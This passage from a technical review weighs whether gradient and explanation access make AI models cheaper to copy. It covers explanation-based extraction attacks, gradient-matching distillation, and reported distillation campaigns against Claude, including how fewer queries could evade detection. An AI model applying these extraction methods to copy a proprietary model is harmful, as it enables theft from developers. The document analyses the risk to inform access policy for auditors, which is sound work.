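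This attack reached only about 40 per cent on CIFAR-10 and also did badly on Fashion-MNIST. It had worked in earlier tests on networks of up to four layers, but Miura and colleagues suggest that the linear regions of deep networks are too small for it.

The method has other problems that could explain the failure. The published formula equates the difference with $\nabla f(x)$ and omits the division by the input. The service in the experiment also averaged 50 gradients along the line instead of computing the integral. With the experiment's value of $\alpha=10^{-8}$, practically none of these points crosses a border between regions. For a piecewise-linear network, the difference then just reproduces the first explanation. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1+10^{-8}$ rounds to 1, which would make the two queries identical. The poor result is therefore little evidence that Integrated Gradients would withstand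 a better attack.

Distorting explanations in simple ways has not worked well either. In one attack that Oksuz and colleagues cover, small adversarial changes to the explanations altered the student's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

### Explanations that are not gradients

LIME and SHAP are often used on tabular data, such as loan or patient records. LIME fits a simple model to the teacher's behaviour around one record. It divides each continuous feature, such as age, into bins, and returns the weight and edges of the bin the record falls in. SHAP gives each feature a positive or negative share of the prediction.

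Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday had earlier built an attack called Autolycus on these explanations. It starts from a few records, asks for an explanation of each, and changes the features that rank highest. If LIME supplies bin edges, the attack moves features just past them. It then queries the new records and trains a student on everything collected. Against a logistic regression on breast cancer data, the student agreed closely with the target after 100 queries.

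In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the explanations contributed to this attack. They measured fidelity across 30 combinations of six datasets and five kinds of model. First they changed randomly chosen features instead of the highest-ranked ones. On average, fidelity was 0.16 percentage points lower with SHAP's ranking than with random choice, and 0.64 points lower with LIME's, both well within the margin of error. Individual combinations ranged from 15.4 points worse to 9.8 points better, with no pattern that an attacker could use to predict when the ranking would help.

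LIME's bin edges did raise fidelity, by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 on a dataset about crops. But by default the edges are the quartiles of the explainer's background data, which divide each feature into four equally common ranges, so they contain no information about the teacher. In the 12 combinations where the service's edges had clearly helped, attackers did as well with quartiles computed from their own records. On the crop data, one record per class was almost enough for this.

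The substitution worked less well when the attacker's records covered only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 classes in a dataset of handwritten digits. Using the service's edges then gave results 5.4 points better than using the attacker's. With broader data, Magara and colleagues could do without explanations. Their own attack, Cutpurse, requests none, but adds a more varied choice of queries and a search for the borders between classes. Its students agreed with the teacher 3.8 points more often than those of Autolycus, though it did 2.5 points worse on purely categorical data.

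An attack that uses explanations can therefore succeed for other reasons. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing each attack with an otherwise identical one that receives no explanations. Milli and colleagues' main experiment comes close to this comparison, since both groups of students had the same architecture and the same source of images.

Cutpurse does not show that true gradients are equally dispensable. Attackers can compute bin edges from background data, but they have to get gradients from the teacher, either directly or through extra output queries. Magara and colleagues also used the explanations only to construct new queries. The rankings decided which features to change, and LIME's bin edges supplied the new values. An attacker can learn much more from the scores behind the rankings. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied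 by the difference between its value and its average, so two records that differ in every feature are enough to recover all the weights.

Gradients would also save few queries on these datasets. The crop records have seven features, so eight output queries estimate every slope for all 17 classes. A decision tree has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its gradient is useless. Gradients save the most queries on smooth models with thousands of inputs, which Cutpurse leaves out.

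### Larger models

In Milli and colleagues' experiments, the saving in queries fell from 1,000-fold for the one-layer network to tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18. The type of model seems to matter more than the difficulty of the task, since the saving for the small convolutional network stayed at 100-fold when the images changed from digits to colour photographs.

A query that returns a gradient for each class supplies 3,073 times as many numbers as an output query on CIFAR-10, whatever the size of the teacher, so the count of numbers does not predict the decline. The extra numbers must therefore help less when the networks are larger. Larger networks' slopes may vary more from one image to the next, or the gradient loss may be harder to reduce, as it was for Srinivas and Fleuret's deeper students. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

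A saving in queries is also different from a gain in accuracy. Oksuz and colleagues report an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which training students to match explanations as well as predictions added 1.25 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. Students on MNIST are usually close to the maximum accuracy already, so the smaller gain there does not contradict Milli and colleagues' 100-fold saving in queries.

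The trend can't be extrapolated very far, because only a few designs lie between the one-layer network, with 7,850 weights, and ResNet-18, with about 11 million, and the students had to reach different levels of accuracy. The data are compatible with the saving continuing to fall with size, in which case it would disappear well before a billion weights, or levelling off at tenfold, in which case gradients would remain very valuable to an attacker.

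Even the tenfold saving comes from a favourable case, in which the service probably returned all ten gradients and the attacker knew the architecture. Most of the saving disappeared when ResNet-18 copied VGG11, with no increase in network size. MEGEX used a larger teacher, with about 21 million weights, but its eightfold saving is relative to an attacker who has no images and estimates gradients poorly. Oksuz and colleagues find that research on attacks through explanations still mostly uses images and tabular data, with very little on text.

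## What is the gradient of a language model, and can a student learn from it?

Because text consists of discrete tokens, a language model's output has a gradient only with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. These vectors are called embeddings, and the model looks them up in a table called the embedding matrix. The number of entries in each vector is the model's width.

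The lookup can also be written as a multiplication. A one-hot vector $o$ has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in the text and 0 everywhere else. If $E$ is the embedding matrix, the embedding is $e=E^\top o$. The formula also accepts fractions, so a mixture of 0.9 "cat" and 0.1 "dog" is a valid input even though nobody can type it. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_o f=E\,\nabla_e f .$$

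Each entry of the one-hot gradient is therefore the dot product of the embedding gradient with one token's embedding.

### Comparing two models

The embedding gradients of two models usually can't be compared directly. The models may have different widths, and even if the widths match, the tenth coordinate of one model's embeddings doesn't correspond to the tenth coordinate of the other's. One-hot gradients can be compared if the models share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because both gradients then have one entry per vocabulary token, in the same order.

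For example, take a vocabulary of three tokens, a teacher of width 2 and a student of width 1. Suppose the text contains "cat", the teacher's embedding gradient there is $(2,-1)$ and the student's is 2:

| Token | Teacher's embedding | Student's embedding | Teacher's one-hot gradient | Student's one-hot gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
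| car | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The last two columns are directly comparable, and the student's only error is in the entry for "car".

A student narrower than its teacher can't match every one-hot gradient. In this example, unless the student's embeddings change, its gradient is a multiple of $(1,\,0.5,\,-1)$ for any text. The teacher's gradient can be any combination of two such columns. The open language model Qwen2.5-0.5B has a width of 896, and the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B has a width of 1,536. At each position, the smaller model's one-hot gradient has at most 896 degrees of freedom, so it can match only part of the larger model's.

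Jafari and colleagues handled different widths another way when they applied their method, which generates training inputs, to text. They perturbed the student's embeddings and converted them for the teacher with a matrix, fitted by least squares to map the student's embedding table onto the teacher's. They treat this map as exact in their proof, but a map from a narrower table to a wider one generally isn't. Their student's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.78 to 80.30. They don't state whether the baseline student had also learned from the teacher's outputs, so the gain may come partly from ordinary distillation.

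The problem is more serious when the two models use different tokenizers, because their positions and vocabulary entries no longer correspond. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives the example of the text "111+11=12". Llama 3 splits it into "111", "+", "11", "=" and "12", and almost never continues with "2", because its tokenizer would have encoded "122" as one token. A student that reads single characters would learn that "2" is the wrong continuation.

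Phan and colleagues can correct the tokenizer mismatch for outputs by computing how likely the teacher is to produce text that the student's tokenizer would split in a given way. If the student's vocabulary is a suitable subset of the teacher's, the conversion is exact and takes a constant number of model evaluations per token. Other vocabularies require either a computationally intensive recursion or an approximation.

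This conversion doesn't extend to gradients in any obvious way. A student can take an input that is half the token "12" and half the token "122", but the teacher has no equivalent input if it splits the two texts into different numbers of tokens. A coarser comparison, such as the importance of each whole word, could still work.

### Gradients as guesses about token swaps

A one-hot gradient gives an estimate of what would happen if one token replaced another. Replacing token $v$ with token $v'$ changes one entry of the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so to first order

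$$f(\text{text with }v')-f(\text{text with }v)\approx(\nabla_o f)_{v'}-(\nabla_o f)_v=\nabla_e f\cdot(e_{v'}-e_v).$$

In the example above, the teacher's gradient predicts that replacing "cat" with "dog" lowers the output by 1, and that replacing it with "car" lowers it by 3. The student's gradient predicts decreases of 1 and 4. Adding the same constant to every entry of a one-hot gradient leaves these predictions unchanged, so if only swaps matter, the student needs to match only the differences between entries.

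One backward pass gives such an estimate for every possible replacement at every position, while exact answers would take a separate query for each. But the estimate assumes that the slope stays constant, and a swap is a long step in embedding space, so the estimate may be inaccurate.

The closest recent measurements of the gradient's accuracy come from interpretability research, which tries to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's values from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change from a gradient. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the two methods on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts that differed by a swapped name or one random token.

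They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. They also tried a second-order correction, $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the component's values and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The last column divides the change into five steps and corrects each one:

| Model and task | First-order error | One correction | Five corrections |
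|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, number comparison | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Across the 14 combinations of model and task, the first-order error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent and depended more on the task than on the size of the model. The corrections removed most of the error in the name task, where the model has to identify who received something in a sentence about two people, but little of it in the factual task, where a random token replaced one word of the prompt.

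Ordinary curvature does not easily explain the factual errors. Adding up the slopes at enough points along the path must give the exact effect, yet with ten points the error on Qwen2.5-1.5B was still 32 per cent. Either the output changes abruptly somewhere along the path, or some mismatch in the measurement adds to the error.

Zhang and Wang also found that curvature at the patched component itself predicted the error poorly. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. A token swap at the input passes through every layer, so its first-order estimate may well be less accurate than these figures suggest, but they did not measure swaps there.

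Smaller changes are easier to estimate. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched individual neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. On a grammar task, replacing the 32 largest estimates in a layer with exact measurements was enough to cut the total error to 1 per cent of the total effect. A factual task needed 5,664 measurements for the same accuracy.

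Zhang and colleagues also found that the errors on one prompt often have the same sign, so they measured a small sample of neurons exactly and added the sample's median error to all the other estimates. At equal running time, this reduced the error by 17 to 26 per cent on Gemma-2-9B and by 14 to 18 per cent on Qwen3-32B, compared with measuring only the neurons with the largest estimated effects. The same idea might improve estimates of token swaps, where an exact measurement is just another query, but they did not try it.

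The second-order correction is less useful for swaps. It depends on $\delta$, so it has to be computed separately for each replacement token, whereas the same gradient can be used for all of them.

### How many numbers a gradient adds

For an image classifier with one output, a gradient query returns thousands of times as many numbers as an output query. The ratio is much smaller for a language model because it outputs many numbers at every position.

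Qwen2.5-1.5B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Given a text of 2,048 tokens, it produces

$$2{,}048\times151{,}936\approx311\text{ million}$$

logits. Most of these numbers are redundant. The last layer of the network computes a vector of 1,536 values at each position, and every logit there is a fixed linear function of those values. The logits for the whole text therefore have at most

$$2{,}048\times1{,}536\approx3.1\text{ million}$$

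degrees of freedom. The fixed linear function has about 233 million coefficients of its own, but a copier has to learn those only once.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, confirmed this redundancy on seven open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They calculated the probabilities of the entire vocabulary from the model's final matrix and the log-probabilities of $d+1$ tokens, where $d$ is the model's width. The extra value makes up for the one the softmax removes. The error was practically zero on all seven models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1,537 of the 151,936 log-probabilities at each position would be enough.

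A vector–Jacobian product, such as the gradient of the text's total log-probability, has one entry for each embedding coordinate. That is also $2{,}048\times1{,}536$, or 3.1 million numbers. The one-hot form has 311 million entries, but these follow from the same 3.1 million and the embedding matrix:

| Response to a text of 2,048 tokens | Numbers returned | Degrees of freedom, at most |
|---|---|---|
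| All logits | 311 million | 3.1 million |
| One gradient, embedding form | 3.1 million | 3.1 million |
| One gradient, one-hot form | 311 million | 3.1 million |
| Log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens | 41,000 | 41,000 |

Adding the gradient therefore at most doubles what a query with full logits returns. The earlier formula, $1+d/k$, gives the same factor of 2 if $d$ and $k$ are both 3.1 million.

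Adding a gradient multiplies the count by a larger factor when the teacher returns less. If the teacher returns only the top 20 log-probabilities, the factor is about 78. If it returns logits at the last position only, the factor is about 2,049, because the output has 1,536 degrees of freedom while the gradient of one of those logits still covers all 2,048 input positions.

Someone who receives only text gets far less information. A token from this vocabulary can carry at most 17.2 bits, and usually carries much less because the model's choices are predictable. In experiments described below, a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher's predictions had an average entropy of 1.97 nats, or 2.8 bits. At that rate, 2,048 generated tokens carry about 730 bytes. The 3.1 million values used to compute the logits take up 6.3 million bytes in 16-bit arithmetic, as does one gradient.

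These counts are upper limits and don't measure usefulness. Distillation pipelines often store only the teacher's top 10 to 128 probabilities at each position, rescaled to sum to 1. The resulting loss doesn't depend on how much probability the student gives to all the other tokens. In a test by Khanbayov and Kurban with the top 256, the teacher gave those other tokens 2.2 per cent of the probability on average. A student trained on the full distribution gave them 4.7 per cent, and one trained on the truncated distribution gave them 7.8 per cent. Truncation made the student worse at the part of the output that the loss left out, but in their more practical runs it mattered less than the choice of teacher and student, even though it discards most of the degrees of freedom.

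The full Jacobian is far larger. Each position's output depends only on that position and earlier ones, but that still leaves about 5 trillion entries for 2,048 tokens. Computing them all would take 3.1 million backward passes, so a student can match only a tiny sample, as with image classifiers.

### Gradient matching on BERT

The clearest test of gradient matching on language models used BERT, a model from 2018 that classifies sentences but doesn't generate text. In *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Li and Sun (2022) trained 6-layer students to copy a 12-layer teacher. They took the gradient of the highest class probability with respect to each token's embedding, scaled it to length 1, and penalised the squared difference between the teacher's gradient and the student's.

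To make the coordinates comparable, they copied the teacher's embedding matrix into the student and froze it. This requires access to the teacher's weights and a student of the same width. When they used DistilBERT, a ready-made small model with different embeddings, they could match gradients only at inner layers, not at the embeddings.

They also had to switch off dropout, a standard technique that sets random units to zero during training and scales up the rest. With a dropout rate of $r$ and a function $f$ that is well approximated by its second-order expansion, the average gradient becomes

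$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f]=\nabla f(x)+\frac{r}{1-r}\,\operatorname{diag}\!\big(\nabla^2 f(x)\big)\,x .$$

With a dropout rate of 10 per cent, the average slope of $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=1$ is 2.22 instead of 2. A student trained with dropout would therefore match the wrong slope to the teacher's. In a trained student, the cosine between the true embedding gradient and the average gradient under dropout was 0.84.

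The first two columns of results come from SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. Saliency agreement is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the teacher's and the student's scores for how much each word mattered. The average score covers five test sets from GLUE:

| Training | Same label as teacher, SST-2 | Saliency agreement, SST-2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
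| Labels only | not reported | not reported | 81.7 |
| Ordinary distillation | 93.7% | 31.2 | 83.1 |
| With embedding gradients | 94.3% | 49.7 | 83.5 |
| With inner-layer gradients as well | 94.9% | 53.5 | 83.7 |

The teacher scored 85.0. The students in the last row also matched some of the teacher's inner values. Matching those values alone raised the average score only from 83.1 to 83.2. With dropout on, the last-row students' score fell from 83.7 to 83.2, so most of the gain disappeared.

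Gradient matching changed the saliency scores a lot but the predictions only a little. Some increase in saliency agreement was to be expected, because the researchers computed the scores from gradients like those they trained the student to match. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, matching embedding gradients raised saliency agreement from 15.8 to 35.6 and label agreement from 87.9 to 89.5 per cent. Adding inner-layer gradients reduced saliency agreement to 28.2. Training took about twice as long as ordinary distillation. Wang and colleagues give one test score per method without error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance.

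*AD-KD* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the gradient to one importance score per token, so the teacher and student don't need to share embeddings. It multiplies the gradient, entry by entry, by the difference between the token's embedding and a padding token's, then takes the length of the resulting vector. This is Integrated Gradients with a single step. The student learns to match the teacher's pattern of scores across the sentence for every possible class.

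The teacher had 110 million parameters and the student 66 million. Compared with ordinary distillation, the student's average score on eight GLUE tasks rose from 81.6 to 83.4 on the development data and from 78.6 to 79.6 on the test data. More than half of the gain on the test data came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. The test score on film reviews fell from 92.0 to 91.8. Wu and colleagues suggest that the student had already learned from the teacher's probabilities how much each word matters in such short sentences.

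The results fluctuated without a clear trend when more steps were used to compute the importance scores. Gradients also aren't available from closed models, so the paper proposes measuring importance by removing words and observing how the output changes, which requires only outputs.

No published experiment appears to match input gradients on a language model with more than a billion parameters. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) uses teachers with up to 9 billion parameters, but it matches differences between the logits of different output tokens, so it needs no gradient from the teacher. The method's name can mislead, since a "score" usually means a derivative of a log-probability.

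Computation alone doesn't explain the gap. Zhang and Wang differentiated through a backward pass, as gradient matching requires, in models with up to 9 billion parameters. But they did this only to measure a model, and training would repeat it at every step.

### Training on perturbed inputs

The most relevant recent evidence comes from a method that trains on perturbed inputs without matching gradients. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained students from random initial weights on web text. A student with 135 million parameters learned from a teacher with 1.7 billion, and a student with 0.5 billion learned from Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the first part of training, the teacher and student both received inputs that no text could produce, and the student learned to match the teacher's predictions on them. They used ordinary distillation for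 the rest of training.

They built the perturbations from one-hot vectors, so teacher and student received the same mixture of tokens despite their different widths. There were three kinds:

- Token noise keeps the original token and adds eight random tokens with small random weights, some of them negative.
- Parallel blending mixes two unrelated documents position by position.
- Adjacent blending merges each pair of neighbouring tokens into one position, for example 0.8 of "black" and 0.2 of "cat".

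Adjacent blending worked best. It reduced the loss on unperturbed text by 0.025 nats for the smaller student and by 0.020 for the larger one. A reduction of 0.020 nats means the student gives the correct next token about 2 per cent more probability on average. The smaller student's additional gain was larger than the 0.017 nats that ordinary distillation had gained over training without a teacher. Two more runs of the larger student gave gains of 0.021 and 0.019 nats. The larger student's average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 52.5 to 53.5 per cent.

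Adjacent blending packs twice as much text into each training step, but the extra text doesn't explain the gain. When Cai and colleagues restricted the perturbed stage to the same text as the baseline, in half as many positions, the gain was still 0.028 nats. Token noise also helped when training text was scarce. With 262 million tokens repeated 16 times, it gained 0.023 and 0.020 nats in two runs, even against a baseline tuned for repeated data.

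The best noise level improved the larger student by 0.012 nats. Less noise did little. At about half the best level, the teacher's loss rose by only 0.07 nats, so its predictions were nearly the same as on ordinary text and the student had little new to learn. Too much noise made the student worse than one trained by ordinary distillation.

To find the source of the gain, Cai and colleagues varied which model received the noise. These results are for the smaller student:

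| Training | Gain over ordinary distillation |
|---|---|
| Same noise for both models | 0.015 nats |
| Separate noise for each model | 0.017 nats |
| Noise for the teacher only | about 0.014 nats |
| Noise for the student only | about 0.005 nats |
| No noise, teacher's predictions softened | at most 0.003 nats |

Perturbing only the teacher's input kept about 90 per cent of the gain. Each of the first three results is an average of three runs. The gain varied by up to 0.008 nats between runs, so the differences among these three results are not meaningful.

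Training on noisy inputs can amount to matching gradients, as an earlier section showed, but only if both models receive the same noise. For one output, small noise $\xi$ and separate noise $\xi'$, each with variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, the first-order terms of the squared error are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[(F(x+\xi)-S(x+\xi))^2\big]&\approx(F-S)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla F-\nabla S\|^2,\\
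\mathbb{E}\big[(F(x+\xi)-S(x+\xi'))^2\big]&\approx(F-S)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla F\|^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla S\|^2,\\
\mathbb{E}\big[(F(x+\xi)-S(x))^2\big]&\approx(F-S)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla F\|^2.
\end{aligned}$$

Only the first loss rewards the student for matching the teacher's slope. The second pushes the student's slope towards zero, and the third doesn't include the student's slope. Cai and colleagues used larger noise and a different loss, but the same distinction applies. Since all three versions gave about the same gain, slope matching can't be the main reason for it.

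They also measured the slopes directly, by taking a small step in the direction of the noise and comparing how the student's and teacher's predictions changed. The correlation between the two changes was at most about 0.03 for every student, with or without noise in training.

They think this happens because noise makes the unstable details of the teacher's predictions harder to fit, so the student mostly learns the patterns that stay the same. One result supports this. When they averaged the teacher's predictions over four noisy versions of each input, the gain fell from 0.0122 to 0.0076 nats, although the average target was the same. They consider this only suggestive because the difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

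### Does the student need the teacher's slopes?

The near-zero correlation might mean that ordinary distillation leaves out almost everything the teacher's gradients contain, in which case a student could gain a lot from training on them. Or it might mean that most of what the gradients contain is irrelevant to predicting text, which would explain how the students in these experiments improved without learning any of it.

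The BERT results give some support to the first reading, because gradient matching brought the student's predictions closer to the teacher's, most clearly on MNLI. The BERT students started with many of the teacher's weights, and after ordinary distillation their saliency scores already correlated with the teacher's at 0.16 to 0.31. A student's slopes are therefore not always as unrelated to its teacher's as they were for Cai and colleagues' students, which started from random weights.

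The second reading fits the small BERT gains and a simple argument about token swaps. Two models that both predict ordinary text well should respond in broadly similar ways when one real word replaces another. If their slopes predicted those responses accurately, the slopes would be similar too. The lack of correlation suggests that the slopes Cai and colleagues measured have little to do with how the models respond to real text. Zhang and Wang's large errors for random tokens suggest the same.

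But the directions Cai and colleagues tested were mixtures of random tokens, added without removing the original word. Slopes towards plausible replacements, such as from "cat" to "dog", might agree much better. In the SDXL comparison described earlier, agreement between slopes also varied greatly across inputs. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* reports no obvious pattern in the wording of the prompts where agreement was poor.

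A first test that takes little compute would be to compare the gradients of two models with the same design and training data but different random initial weights. If the models predict equally well but their gradients are uncorrelated, then most of the gradient depends on the random initial weights, and there is no reason to train a student to match it.

The decisive experiment would add the teacher's actual gradients to the distillation loss. One student would learn from outputs alone and another from outputs and one-hot gradients, with the same initial weights and the same text. A third would receive gradients from other texts, to check whether any gain comes merely from the extra penalty. The researchers would tune the weight of the gradient term and repeat the comparison with different amounts of text. They would then use new text to measure the correlation between slopes, the loss,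 and how often the student agrees with the teacher before and after a real word swap.

If the slopes became similar and the student also predicted better or agreed with the teacher more often, the gradients would contain information that students lack. If the slopes became similar but nothing else improved, matching the gradients would be unnecessary. If the slopes stayed different, as they did for Srinivas and Fleuret's deeper image classifiers, the optimisation would have failed and the question would remain open.

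The experiment is practical at a small scale. Cai and colleagues' runs with the 135-million-parameter student took about 20 hours each on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, and computing and matching gradients would roughly double that time. A result at this size might not hold for teachers and students hundreds of times larger.

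## Would gradient access make a frontier model cheaper to steal?

Most frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, are closed, meaning that the weights stay on the developer's servers. Customers send prompts through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, and they receive text in return. Some services also return the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens.

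*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict outside safety testers to black-box access. The testers can query the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, but they can't see its activations, gradients or weights.

### Who wants gradients, and why

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have white-box access, which includes gradients. Charnock and colleagues put gradients in the highest of their three levels of access. They link this level to the "more innovative" methods that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for, rather than to current practice. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety researchers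 should have the same access as a laboratory's own staff. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) more cautiously treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that black-box access avoids some of the risks of stronger access, and leaves open when an audit needs more.

These proposals use "gradients" to mean different things. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) refers to parameter gradients, whereas Casper and colleagues' main example is the input gradient of an image classifier. The difference matters for theft. In the toy network at $(2,1)$, the derivative of the cat score with respect to the weight from $x_1$ into $h_1$ is 4. Anyone who knows that $x_1=2$ can divide 4 by 2 to get the weight from $h_1$ to the cat score, which is 2. The input gradient, $(3,1)$, mixes the weights of both hidden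 units. Parameter gradients are also very large. For a model with 100 billion weights, they would be 200 gigabytes per response in 16-bit arithmetic.

Auditors would use input gradients mainly to search for inputs that make a model fail. With images, they can follow the gradient with respect to the pixels. For text, Casper and colleagues describe methods that search over embeddings and then convert the result into real tokens, and others that use the gradient to choose promising edits. Gradients also help explain individual decisions.

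Auditors without gradient access can estimate gradients from many outputs, or develop an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. The second method has worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Casper and colleagues regard many such methods as inefficient substitutes for direct gradient access.

Demand for gradients may be limited, however. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They found parameter gradients essential only for research on robustness, which accounted for seven of the papers. One interviewee said that interpretability techniques were all based on activations. Their recommended features for a research API include logits and fine-tuning but not gradients. Their review dates from 2023, and newer methods such as attribution patching do use gradients.

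### Copying through text alone

Thieves already copy closed models without gradients. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using answers from its language model Claude to improve their own. It reports over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all.

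In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators about a later, larger campaign, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

Other companies have made similar accusations without giving comparable numbers. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Mahmood said in written testimony to the same committee that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation.

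These are accusations by companies with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, for example, uses its account to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It says the accused laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved. The baseline for judging what gradients would add is therefore incomplete, because we know the number of exchanges but not the gain in quality they produced.

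The laboratories probably used the answers to improve models they had already trained. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the Alibaba-linked campaign collected about 58 billion tokens. By the common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with roughly 3 billion parameters from scratch, and a much larger model would need far more text. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which can provide rewards for reinforcement learning rather than text to imitate.

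At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 58 billion tokens would cost about $580,000. Cutting the number of queries tenfold would therefore save about half a million dollars, which is little to a company that trains large models. Such a company may value the lower risk of detection more than the money.

### Why gradients might help a thief a lot

On small image classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries by factors of 10 to 1,000. If even a tenfold reduction carried over to language models, 28.8 million exchanges would become 2.9 million, and at the same daily rate the campaign would have taken four and a half days instead of 45. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few capabilities, and says it detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. A campaign with a tenth of the queries would be harder to notice before it finished.

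Gradients also contain information that a text interface can't provide, such as a rough estimate of the effect of every possible token swap. Measurements by Cai and colleagues suggest that ordinary students don't learn this from outputs.

If a company went straight from sharing only text to sharing logits and gradients, most of the added risk could come from the logits. Charnock and colleagues' white-box level of access includes full logits and activations as well as gradients. By the estimates in the previous section, full logits can carry more than 8,000 times as much information as the generated text, and adding a gradient at most doubles that.

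An attacker can also work out the model's width from a large enough collection of logits, because of the redundancy described in the previous section. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues that inferred such design details from log-probabilities, without using gradients.

### Why they might help only a little

Charnock and colleagues also warn that activations and gradients could help evaluators recover a model's internal parameters, citing Milli and colleagues' work on small networks. That method does not transfer to transformers. The experiments with approximate copies are a better guide to the risk, and in those the saving from gradients was smallest for the largest networks. Nobody has measured whether there is still a saving at the size of a frontier model.

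A thief would also have trouble using the gradients. The campaigns probably improved existing models. Those models usually have their own tokenizers, so their gradients can't be compared directly with the teacher's. The thief could train a new student with the teacher's tokenizer, but would lose the benefit of starting from a capable model. If the service returned gradients with respect to embeddings, the thief would also need the teacher's embedding matrix to convert them into one-hot form.

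Even a student that can use the gradients may not need them. Cai and colleagues' students improved on ordinary text without learning their teacher's gradients. Fisher and colleagues' random-feature analysis also includes cases where using gradients makes predictions worse.

Gradients are least promising for long tasks. Anthropic says the three campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. In such work, a model takes many steps and adjusts to the result of each. The gradient of one recorded attempt shows how a slight change to the input would alter the probability of the same sequence of tokens. It doesn't show what the model would have done if a program had crashed halfway through, which a thief can find out by running another attempt. Tokens are also discrete choices, so a gradient can pass from one step to the next only through an approximation.

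The accused laboratories seem to have wanted more reasoning text. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer step by step, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Access to a model's full reasoning might help them more than access to its gradients.

### Queries, compute or the student's capacity

How much it helps to use fewer queries depends on what limits the copy's quality. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these limits on language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, using up to 512 billion tokens.

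They start from a formula for ordinary training on text, which predicts a model's loss $L$ from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

$E$ is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. In distillation, the student's loss depends on its own size, the number of tokens it trains on, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

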